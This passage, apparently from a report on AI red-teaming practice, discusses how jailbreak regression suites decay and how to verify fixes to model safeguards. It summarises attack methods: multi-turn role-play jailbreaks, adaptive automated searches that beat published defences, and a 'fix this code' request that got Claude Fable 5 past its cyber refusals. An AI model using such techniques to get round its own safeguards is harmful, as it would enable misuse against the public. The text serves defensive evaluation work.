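It is safer to remove near-duplicates first, meaning attacks whose success rates have always risen and fallen together. The team can keep long-dormant attacks but run them only before major releases. It should keep the record of any attack it removes from the suite, since records cost almost nothing to store.

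### How a suite decays

Old attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, found that smaller models sometimes looked safer than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and gave incoherent or off-topic answers. If a developer replaces a model with a smaller, cheaper one, its test results may appear to improve for the same reason.

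Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report a similarly ambiguous result in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They put 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose on average from 11.08% to 18.65%, but fell for three of the larger models. Those three may have been robust, failed to understand the wrapped requests, or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. The automated judging may also have contributed to the drop.

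A team can distinguish between some of these explanations by putting a harmless request in the same wrapper. If the new model answers the harmless request and refuses the harmful one, the safeguard is probably working. If the answer to the harmless request is garbled, the wrapper probably no longer works on this model. If the model refuses the harmless request, it is probably reacting to the wrapper, and an attacker may need only a different one.

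Training a model on an attack also makes that attack less useful for testing. Once engineers have trained the assistant to refuse Mara's conversation, the attack can still show whether a later version has lost that training, but it no longer measures resistance to new attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, warn that collections of attacks are so small that models quickly overfit to them, learning their specific patterns while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

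Both kinds of decay make the overall score look better than it should. Suppose a suite has 100 attacks, of which engineers have used 60 in training and another 20 no longer work for technical reasons. If five of the remaining 20 succeed, the overall success rate is 5%, but the rate among those 20 is 25%. The team would also miss any new type of attack that nobody had added, a blind spot that *Jailbreak Foundry* attributes to small or stale suites.

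### Keeping some findings out of training

The usual remedy is to split the findings into a training set, which engineers may use to build fixes, and a held-out set, which they may not see. If a fix works on both, the model has probably learned something more general than the training examples.

Teams have to split findings between the training and held-out sets by underlying weakness. If Mara's conversation goes into training and a lightly reworded copy goes into the held-out set, the model can pass by recognising the copy. It is better to hold out whole groups, such as every attack in one language or every attack on one part of the product.

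When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections, attacks that insert unauthorised instructions into what a model reads, such as a web page or an email, they ranked the attacks by how often each succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out for testing one dataset from each broad area of use and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with access to files and tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and up to 89%.

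Those figures look poor beside one in OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *GPT-Red* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the system's direct prompt injections, the kind a user types into the chat. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the held-out tests use injections in third-party material, and the researchers made those tests hard on purpose. Still, publishing only the best figure would give a very different impression of the model.

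GPT-5.6 resisted every stored attack that human testers had written for a 2025 competition. But when OpenAI's automated attacker made new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a team that keeps choosing the version with the best held-out score gradually fits its model to that set. *ReSI* reports that some of the tests in its final evaluation overlapped with those used to choose between repairs, and that these results are not independent evidence. A team can address this by moving old held-out attacks into training and replacing them with new findings.

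The split carries a safety risk because the developer deliberately leaves some known attacks out of training. Leaving the original attack unfixed would be hard to justify for a dangerous finding. The team can instead train on the original and hold out several variants, though this test will be easier than one with an entirely unfamiliar weakness.

### Microsoft's Phi models

One red team tested successive releases of Microsoft's small Phi models from 2024. Phi-3's harmful responses to the team's prompts fell by 75% on average, but *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* doesn't say whether Microsoft kept those prompts out of training. An unknown part of the fall may therefore come from training on them.

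The red team returned to test Phi-3.5, which Microsoft announced in August 2024, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The larger of the two models resisted common jailbreaks, but role-play over several turns still got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

The team then spent two weeks testing Phi-4, which Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. Five of the six red teamers they thank are also listed as contributors to the Phi-3 report, so the testers probably remembered much of what the team had learned earlier. They found that Phi-4 behaved much like the Phi-3 family, and Microsoft used further rounds of training to address several risky behaviours they identified.

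The testers also tried attack strings that they had made on Phi-3. An automated search produces such a string by changing it piece by piece until the model complies with a harmful request. None of the strings worked on Phi-4, but Microsoft had also replaced the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. The search had tuned the strings to the old pieces, so they might have failed on Phi-4 even if it had been no safer. A fresh search against Phi-4 would have been a better test, but the report doesn't mention one. A regression suite that stored only the strings would have recorded an improvement in safety. If it had also stored the search method and the model's tokenizer, a later tester could have seen the problem and run the search again.

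### Automated attackers as a store of memory

A model trained to attack can preserve more than a list of attacks because it can make new ones. Early automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. By December 2025, the company was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

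Its successor, GPT-Red, learned by attacking a varied group of models being trained at the same time to resist it. To check whether it lost old skills as it gained new ones, Wallace and colleagues tested later versions of it against earlier versions of a defending model. The later attackers did better against nearly all of those earlier defenders. OpenAI reports that in the scenarios from the human competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human testers.

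GPT-Red's skill resembles tacit knowledge, since it is stored in the model's weights and nobody can read it as instructions. But OpenAI can copy it and won't lose it when a tester resigns. GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so it would be a poor replacement for Mara, whose finding was a multi-turn jailbreak. Its skill also depended on training against varied opponents. When the researchers trained an attacker against a single model, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. And although GPT-Red can break a model, it has no record of why the developer rejected a particular fix two years ago.

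*ReSI*, from October 2026, stores successful attacks as its memory. When it retrains a model on them, it tries several methods and adopts the best result that doesn't make the model much less useful. To test whether the repairs generalised, the researchers used X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns. Its average success rate over four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. This is better evidence than the Phi-3 figure because X-Teaming was kept out of training, but it comes from single runs scored by a language model.

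The system saves each successful attack with its source, the request, the model's answer and the judgement, but discards the failures. Its judge scores answers from one to five, and only a five counts as a success. A four means the answer contained clearly prohibited content but did not fully do what the attacker asked, as in near misses like Mara's half-written scam letters.

*ReSI* also makes limited use of its older data. It can mix examples from earlier rounds into new training to stop the model from forgetting them. In the second round, it used none for the selected Qwen model or DeepSeek, but 484 of Ministral's 1,088 examples were old. In the third round, 1,680 of DeepSeek's 8,400 examples were old. The models didn't get worse on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so this may have been enough. But the final evaluation doesn't rerun the first round's successful attacks, which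 would have been the most direct test of forgetting.

*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies the same method to a model with 35 billion parameters. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 64.78% on the previous version to 32.08%, but the success rate on HarmBench rose from 0.25% to 1.25%. Most of that rise appeared after the researchers rebuilt the model so that hazardous knowledge could be removed, and before they retrained it for safety. On a test of 400 requests, the rise would amount to four more successful attacks, which could be chance. The researchers still treat forgetting as a general problem, because later updates can overwrite the parameters that hold earlier safety training. They propose adding a separate safety memory to the model and replaying old training examples.

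### Who can read the records

A complete record of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it, so developers can't let everyone read it. Maple and colleagues withhold their exact prompts, templates and code, and reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They say publishing the attack set could help attackers and let developers fit their models to it. An older MLCommons safety benchmark addresses the problem of fitting by publishing a practice set of prompts and keeping the official test private.

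Access restrictions also limit who can use what a team has learned. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use GPT-Red's skills. An outside firm hired to test the next release would therefore start without what GPT-Red has learned, unless OpenAI ran it on the firm's behalf. Conversely, Mara's firm may keep her transcripts when its contract ends and leave the developer with only a summary. The contract should state who keeps the full record and whether a rival firm that takes over the testing may read it.

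Restricting access to a record also makes it easier to lose. If only two testers can open a file, the organisation again depends on those two people staying, and the odds of loss are the same as those worked out earlier for a flaw that two people know about. Someone outside the red team should be able to restore access. The developer could also give all its testers an index that lists the type of flaw, the versions affected, the date of the fix and whom to ask for the full record, but leaves out the attack itself. A new tester would then at least know that the role-play finding exists and how to request it.

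Engineers who build fixes should see the training set but not the held-out set, so they need a different level of access from the testers. If Mara advises them, she could still spoil the test without anyone opening a file, because she knows all her own variants and might make a helpful remark about a held-out one.

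## How to tell whether a fix to a model works

According to Mara's record, her attack worked in 14 of 20 runs before the fix and in 1 of 20 after it. That is clearly an improvement, but the true success rate could still be above 20%. All the runs also used the same conversation, so a reworded attack might work every time. The new classifier might also be blocking novelists' requests.

A thorough verification consists of five tests. The checker reproduces the flaw on the old version, repeats the attack on the new one, tries variants of the attack, designs new attacks based on how the fix works, and checks whether the fix has introduced new faults or needless refusals. These tests require different knowledge, so the best person for one may be a poor choice for another.

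### Reproducing the flaw on the old version

The checker first repeats the finder's attack on the version that had the flaw, to test the set-up and get a success rate to compare later results with. This step requires the finder's full record but no particular skill at attacking, and it doesn't yet test the fix.

Using the finder's original result as the baseline instead of running this test makes almost any fix look good, because a red team reports the attacks that succeeded. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts once each. Unknown to the testers, 900 of the prompts work 2% of the time and 100 work half the time. The team can expect 18 successes from the first group and 50 from the second, so it reports 68 findings. If someone replays those 68 once each on the same unchanged model, only about 25 will succeed, which would look like a 63% drop in successful attacks even though nothing was fixed.

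Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 18 weak prompts got into the record by luck, and on average fewer than one of them will succeed again when rerun. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the findings first and then measuring them with new runs on the old version. Mara's 14 out of 20 is a fair baseline if she left out the run in which she discovered the attack. It would be too high if she had tried ten wordings 20 times each and reported only the best.

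### Replaying the attack

A replay needs the same materials, and a computer can run it as part of a regression suite. Deciding how many replays are enough is harder. Even without a fix, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time fails a single replay 90% of the time. The chance that it fails *n* replays in a row is 0.9^*n*, which is 35% for ten replays and drops just below 5% at 29. The checker therefore needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

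| True success rate of the attack | Chance that one replay fails | Replays needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The checker can also calculate how high the attack's true success rate could plausibly be after a clean result. If the attack failed in all *n* replays, the upper 95% bound on its success rate *p* is the value for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*. That is about 15% for zero successes in 20 replays and about 1% for zero in 300. The attack succeeded once in 20 replays against Mara's fix, which raises the bound to about 22%.

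These calculations assume that the replays are independent and that the success rate stays the same. At temperature zero, a model may give nearly the same answer every time, so the checker may learn little more from 300 replays than from one. The developer's systems may also flag his account after several blocked attempts, so that later replays fail for a reason a new attacker wouldn't face. He should use the settings that real users get and start each replay in a fresh session, from a new account if necessary.

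A pass shows that the original attack now seldom works under those conditions, but it may show little else. Gemma 3, for instance, did well in Mitra's replays but performed the worst of its family against new attacks.

### Trying variants

To write good variants, the checker needs an idea of the weakness behind the attack. A checker who knows that Mara suspects long conversations are the weakness can try a long conversation without role-play, or the same approach with a different kind of fraud. If he had only the transcript, he would probably just change the names and the story.

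Extra runs don't make up for a lack of variants. Suppose a tester writes 30 variants of an attack, runs each ten times and sees no successes. Even if he had drawn those 30 at random from all possible variants, about 3/30, or 10%, of the rest could still work reliably. But he made them up himself, and no formula can account for the ones he didn't think of. The problem is worse if the engineers tend to overlook the same variants he does.

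If the fix passes, it covers the kinds of variant the checker tried. That is much better evidence than a replay, provided the engineers hadn't already trained on those variants.

### Attacking the fix with knowledge of it

In the fourth test, the checker finds out how the fix works and designs an attack to defeat it, rather than varying the old attack. This takes details of the fix's design, skill at attacking and plenty of time. It also helps if the checker can see how a classifier scores each attempt.

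The best evidence for the value of this test comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had used stored prompts or generic automated attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

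The automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed an attack, scored the result, adjusted the attack and tried again, often with a language model suggesting the changes. Two defences that use extra instructions to keep a model on the user's task had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stored attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted attacks got past them. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attacks' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adapted attacks got past three of four separate detector models more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

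A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task to check whether outside text is steering it. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design. Knowing the design clearly helped, but a newcomer with a good search tool could have shown that the defence was weak. This was one defence on one model, so testing other fixes might depend more on inside knowledge.

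The researchers also ran a public competition with over 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the participants collectively broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison favors the participants because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people, but it is still a good reason not to leave the fourth test entirely to software.

The study is a limited guide to real attacks. Nasr and colleagues picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and allowed themselves a great deal of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not what resources a criminal would need to break it. They also tested most defences alone, whereas a commercial product usually combines several. However, they report that stacking detectors did not stop their attacks.

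Later results have mostly been similar. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence it did not break was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

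The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound at 0.02% for 15,000 clean attempts, but it assumes that the attempts are independent, and the attacker chose each one based on earlier ones. A different attacker might think of something else. The filter's task was also easier than that of most safeguards, because a program can search an answer for a known secret, whereas no fixed phrase identifies every scam letter.

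Passing the fourth test never proves that a fix is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of that evidence depends on who tried to break the fix, what they knew and how long they spent. Readers can judge the result if a developer reports that two testers with the classifier's design and scores failed to break it in 40 hours, but they learn little from a statement that the fix withstood expert red teaming. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a good example. It retests published safeguards with attacks designed for each one, and identifies the single defence for which the researchers lacked the resources to do this.

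Someone should also read the model's answers to attacks that succeeded or nearly succeeded. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand because the models that developers use as judges can be fooled. A checker who relies on such a judge may count gibberish as a successful attack, or a harmful answer as a refusal.

### Looking for new faults and needless refusals

The fifth test catches a fix that passes the other tests by refusing too much. The harmless requests in the regression suite help, but the checker also needs to know what else ordinary users ask for, such as a leaflet warning a bank's customers about fraud. Mara may be worse at this than someone who answers customer complaints.

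Evaluators increasingly measure safety and usefulness together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much of an agent's usefulness remains once a defence is added. The protocol also counts how often the defence asks the user to approve an action. Each request is a nuisance, and an attacker may be able to talk the user into agreeing.

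A small rise in needless refusals can affect many requests and still be hard to detect. If a fix raises the share of harmless requests that the system blocks from 1% to 2%, a service that handles a million such requests a day will block 10,000 more. With 30 harmless test prompts, a checker would expect an average of 0.3 blocked before the fix and 0.6 after it, so he would probably miss the change. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, he would need a separate sample of about 2,300 harmless prompts for each version.

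Some fixes make a model less useful almost exclusively to people in one profession. In a later post about the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the system passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. It acknowledges that Fable is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A test on general office tasks would not have shown this.

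A pass means the fix has not noticeably harmed the model's responses to the kinds of request in the sample. As with variants, the result covers only what the checker thought to include.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

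Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a launch-day post in which Davies of UK AISI reported "substantial progress" towards one. Within hours of getting access, his team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task.

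Amazon's researchers found a simpler method. Kahn (2026) describes it in *‘Fix this code’*, based on an account by Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable software with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems, but produced patches when they asked it to repair the code. The model has to find a vulnerability to patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weak points.

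Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Export controls followed on June 12. They barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic trained the new classifier before the controls ended on June 30.

| Job | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Amazon's researchers | A report that reached both Anthropic and the government |
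| Building the fix | Anthropic, "working closely with the government" | A new classifier |
| Measuring the fix | Anthropic | The classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases |
| Vouching for the safeguards | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong, as reported by Anthropic |
| Deciding on release | The US government | Controls lifted |

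Anthropic does not say how many replays the 99% figure is based on. To support "over 99%" with 95% confidence, a tester would need at least 299 replays without a success. Anthropic may well have run many more. It also doesn't say whether it reran Amazon's own examples or applied the technique to other software. Using other software would have partly tested variants.

CAISI's verdict is limited evidence about the fix. It covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, as well as the new ones, so it can't show whether the new classifier made a difference. CAISI also belongs to the department that imposed the controls, and the government had helped with the fix. If the same officials advised on the classifier and tested it, they were not fully independent.

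The lifting of the controls doesn't settle whether the fix worked either. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the decision followed security commitments by Anthropic. The company promised to give government evaluators early access to major models and their safeguards, and to share the safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks so that others can test them. These promises are useful for future testing, but they aren't evidence about this fix.

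The fourth test took place mainly after the model returned. Anthropic opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable. A month after the controls ended, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, whose comparison covered cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Fable's safeguards held, which is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but the comparison didn't test this fix specifically.

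On the fifth test, Anthropic gives no figure for how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags during routine coding and debugging. The system sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than none. Moussouris had warned that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic did block the technique, but the fix also interferes with legitimate work. Moussouris still objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" after the model returned.

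### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, said for the administration that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

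Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On June 12 it mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case against the controls.

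Anthropic had a great deal to lose and chose the comparison itself, but its evidence is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The other side has not backed its public claims with a comparable test, so Anthropic has the stronger case about Amazon's technique. But the two sides may have been discussing different things. On June 12 Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it was inferring which report had prompted the order. If the other five companies found something worse, Anthropic's comparison does not cover it.

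Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published the draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical. A jailbreak gets a score for each of four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

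The total sets the minimum severity, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is treated as informational only. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

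Amazon's technique was easy to use and, after the press coverage, easy to learn about. It still rates zero on this scale if weaker models can do the same things, but it would rate near the top if it had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos. The June dispute is therefore only about the first score. The company whose model was in question drafted the rule that gives that score so much weight.

The rule is sensible, since help that an attacker can get elsewhere adds little danger. But the result depends on which other models the grader uses for comparison, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale. They want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals, and a third-party body to take over the grading later. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google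 DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the standard severity scores for software vulnerabilities.

### When one attempt in a hundred still works

Severity also determines how much a remaining failure rate matters. If an attack still works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. In 300 attempts, it is 95%. A fraudster needs only one good scam letter, which he can send to thousands of people, so a fix that stops Mara's attack 99% of the time would give only modest protection against someone who automates the attempts.

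A checker should report how harmful the answers from successful attacks were, as well as how many attacks succeeded. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases Fable may still provide information in response to Amazon's technique, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If that is right, even a hundred such answers would do little damage.

Current models have failure rates in this range even for very dangerous requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% for the first model and 95% for the second.

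Real attempts are not fully independent, and very different situations can produce the same average success rate. A 1% rate may mean that every attack works once in a hundred tries, or that one attack in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack is useless, but anyone who finds the right one has a reliable jailbreak. This case is also easier to fix, because the engineers have a specific attack to study. The checker can tell the two cases apart only by recording each attack's success rate separately.

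The 63% figure also holds only if nobody stops the attacker. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect and investigate jailbreaks. If a developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, an attack with a 1% success rate has less than a 10% chance of working before the ban, and the attacker would need ten accounts to get back to 63%. The ban is part of the fix, so someone has to verify it too. Checkers often use accounts that are exempt from bans, so they would need an ordinary account to test it.

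## Why the finder is well placed to check the fix

Mara has a head start on three of the five tests: reproducing the flaw, replaying the attack and trying variants. Another checker could work from her record, but would have to read it, rebuild her set-up and ask her about anything she left out. Mara can start as soon as she has the fixed version, which matters if the launch is two days away.

She also knows which details of the attack mattered. Suppose that before reporting her nine-turn conversation, she left out one turn at a time and ran each shortened version 20 times. From those 180 runs, she learned that the fifth turn, a joke about the weather, made no difference. If the engineers' new classifier happens to react to the joke, the original conversation will fail and the fix will seem to work. Mara would delete the joke and try again. A newcomer without her results would have to repeat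 the 180 runs on the old version to learn this, and he might not think to.

The engineers in this example have blocked one instance of the attack without fixing its cause. Mara is well placed to notice this because she found the attack by developing a theory of why the assistant fails, and she can use that theory to predict which other attacks should work.

### OpenAI and the UK institute in 2025

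The fullest public account of a finder checking fixes to an AI system is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute probed prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the institute tested them again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations based on what the institute had found.

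UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. One group of flaws let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's configuration. A checker who attacked only the model would have missed these flaws, but UK AISI knew which routes it had used.

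OpenAI reports that UK AISI, which found the flaws, also judged that the full system's safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who triggered that many flags would probably have been banned before finishing the attack.

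The institute had been attacking the safeguards since May and should have been getting better at it, so its finding that the later versions were harder to break is fairly good evidence of improvement. But the finding was reported by OpenAI, which it makes look good, and it covers the whole system rather than individual fixes. OpenAI doesn't say how many of its fixes the institute retested or how many it broke again.

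OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on launch day in July 2025, describes testing and patching that were still under way. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the new product. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing. At launch, the only public evidence that the latest patches worked was OpenAI's own statement.

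### Later releases

UK AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then made several changes to them. According to OpenAI, the institute could not verify the final safeguards in April 2026 because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers confirmed that later configurations resisted strategies that had worked before, and the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those testers' campaigns. But the system card gives no such result for UK AISI's jailbreak.

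UK AISI then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A checker who only replayed the reported attacks might have concluded that the fixes worked, but the institute had seen new jailbreaks after each round of fixes.

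Having the finder check a fix doesn't help much if they only rerun the original attack. During its own automated testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further fixes, the same attack succeeded on none. OpenAI found the jailbreak, built the fix and checked it, but the 0% result applies only to that attack. The same system card includes UK AISI's warning about similar jailbreaks.

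OpenAI reports that human testers found weaknesses in how dots, its always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, handled sensitive information and when they asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies, retested selected scenarios, and reports that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios. It describes the testers as "deeply familiar with our models and systems" but doesn't say whether the people who found the problems also ran the retests.

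### Two flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day

In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have used to control the computer systems the agent had access to during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. According to OpenAI's post, CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections, but CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers. The testers then combined the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the full chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

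None of these accounts mentions a retest, including OpenAI's post and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement from the agency that houses CAISI. CAISI may have checked the fix without either organisation reporting it. A basic check would have been quick, because five replays are usually enough to test an attack that works half the time.

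But a replay would not have shown which part of the chain OpenAI had broken. If the engineers had only stopped the hijacking, every replay would have failed, but both software flaws would have remained for anyone who found another way to reach them. CAISI had studied the flaws separately before combining them, so it could have tested each one. A checker who had only the finished attack would first have had to identify the separate flaws.

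### How often software fixes are incomplete

The finder's knowledge of a flaw's cause is most valuable when fixes often miss that cause. Security researchers have counted such cases in ordinary software for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. According to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Maddie Stone, a member of the team, counted 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022, at least nine of which were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched (Stone 2022). For the whole of 2022, Google (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. Stone (2022) calls for more comprehensive patching and regression tests.

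Stone's examples show how fixes miss the cause. In Windows and Chromium, developers blocked the path the original demonstration took, and attackers reached the same flaw by a different path. A fix for Apple's iOS checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, in 2013, but the fix regressed in 2016 and the flaw turned up as a zero-day in 2022.

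Stone wants vendors to show their planned fix, before it ships, to the person who reported the flaw. That person would judge whether it deals with the root cause, alongside the vendor's own analysis. Project Zero's members report flaws for a living, so they would naturally want a say in the fixes. But in the Windows and Chromium cases, a reporter who understood the flaw would have had a good chance of noticing that the other path was still open.

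These counts likely overstate how often fixes fail, because they start from successful attacks, and attackers look for badly fixed flaws. Two academic studies start from the fixes instead. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of four large operating systems and found that between 14.8% and 24.4% were incorrect. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 security fixes from 682 open-source projects. About 7% failed to close the security hole completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Yin and colleagues included bugs of every kind.

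Yin and colleagues also found that the developers and reviewers responsible for incorrect fixes usually didn't know enough about the code involved. Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This supports giving the check to someone with the right knowledge, but what Mara knows well is the flaw, and she may never have seen the classifier's code.

Mara's advantage over a newcomer matters more when more fixes are incomplete. Suppose that 30 of every 100 fixes block the reported attack but leave its cause in place. If Mara would catch 90% of these incomplete fixes and a newcomer would catch 50%, she would wrongly pass three and he would wrongly pass 15. If only seven in 100 were incomplete, as in Li and Paxson's study, she would pass fewer than one and he would pass three or four, so her advantage might not be worth much trouble to obtain. No comparable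 figure exists for fixes to AI models, but UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that incomplete fixes are common.

The 90% and 50% are invented, and the software studies can't supply real values because none of them compares fixes verified by the finder with fixes verified by someone else. The studies show that fixes often miss the cause, so knowing the cause is useful to a checker, but it is still an inference that the finder is better at catching such fixes.

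### What bug bounty platforms pay for

Bug bounty platforms connect companies with outside hackers, who earn a reward for each valid flaw they report. Several platforms also pay for retests, but their rules differ on who gets the work and what counts as a completed retest.

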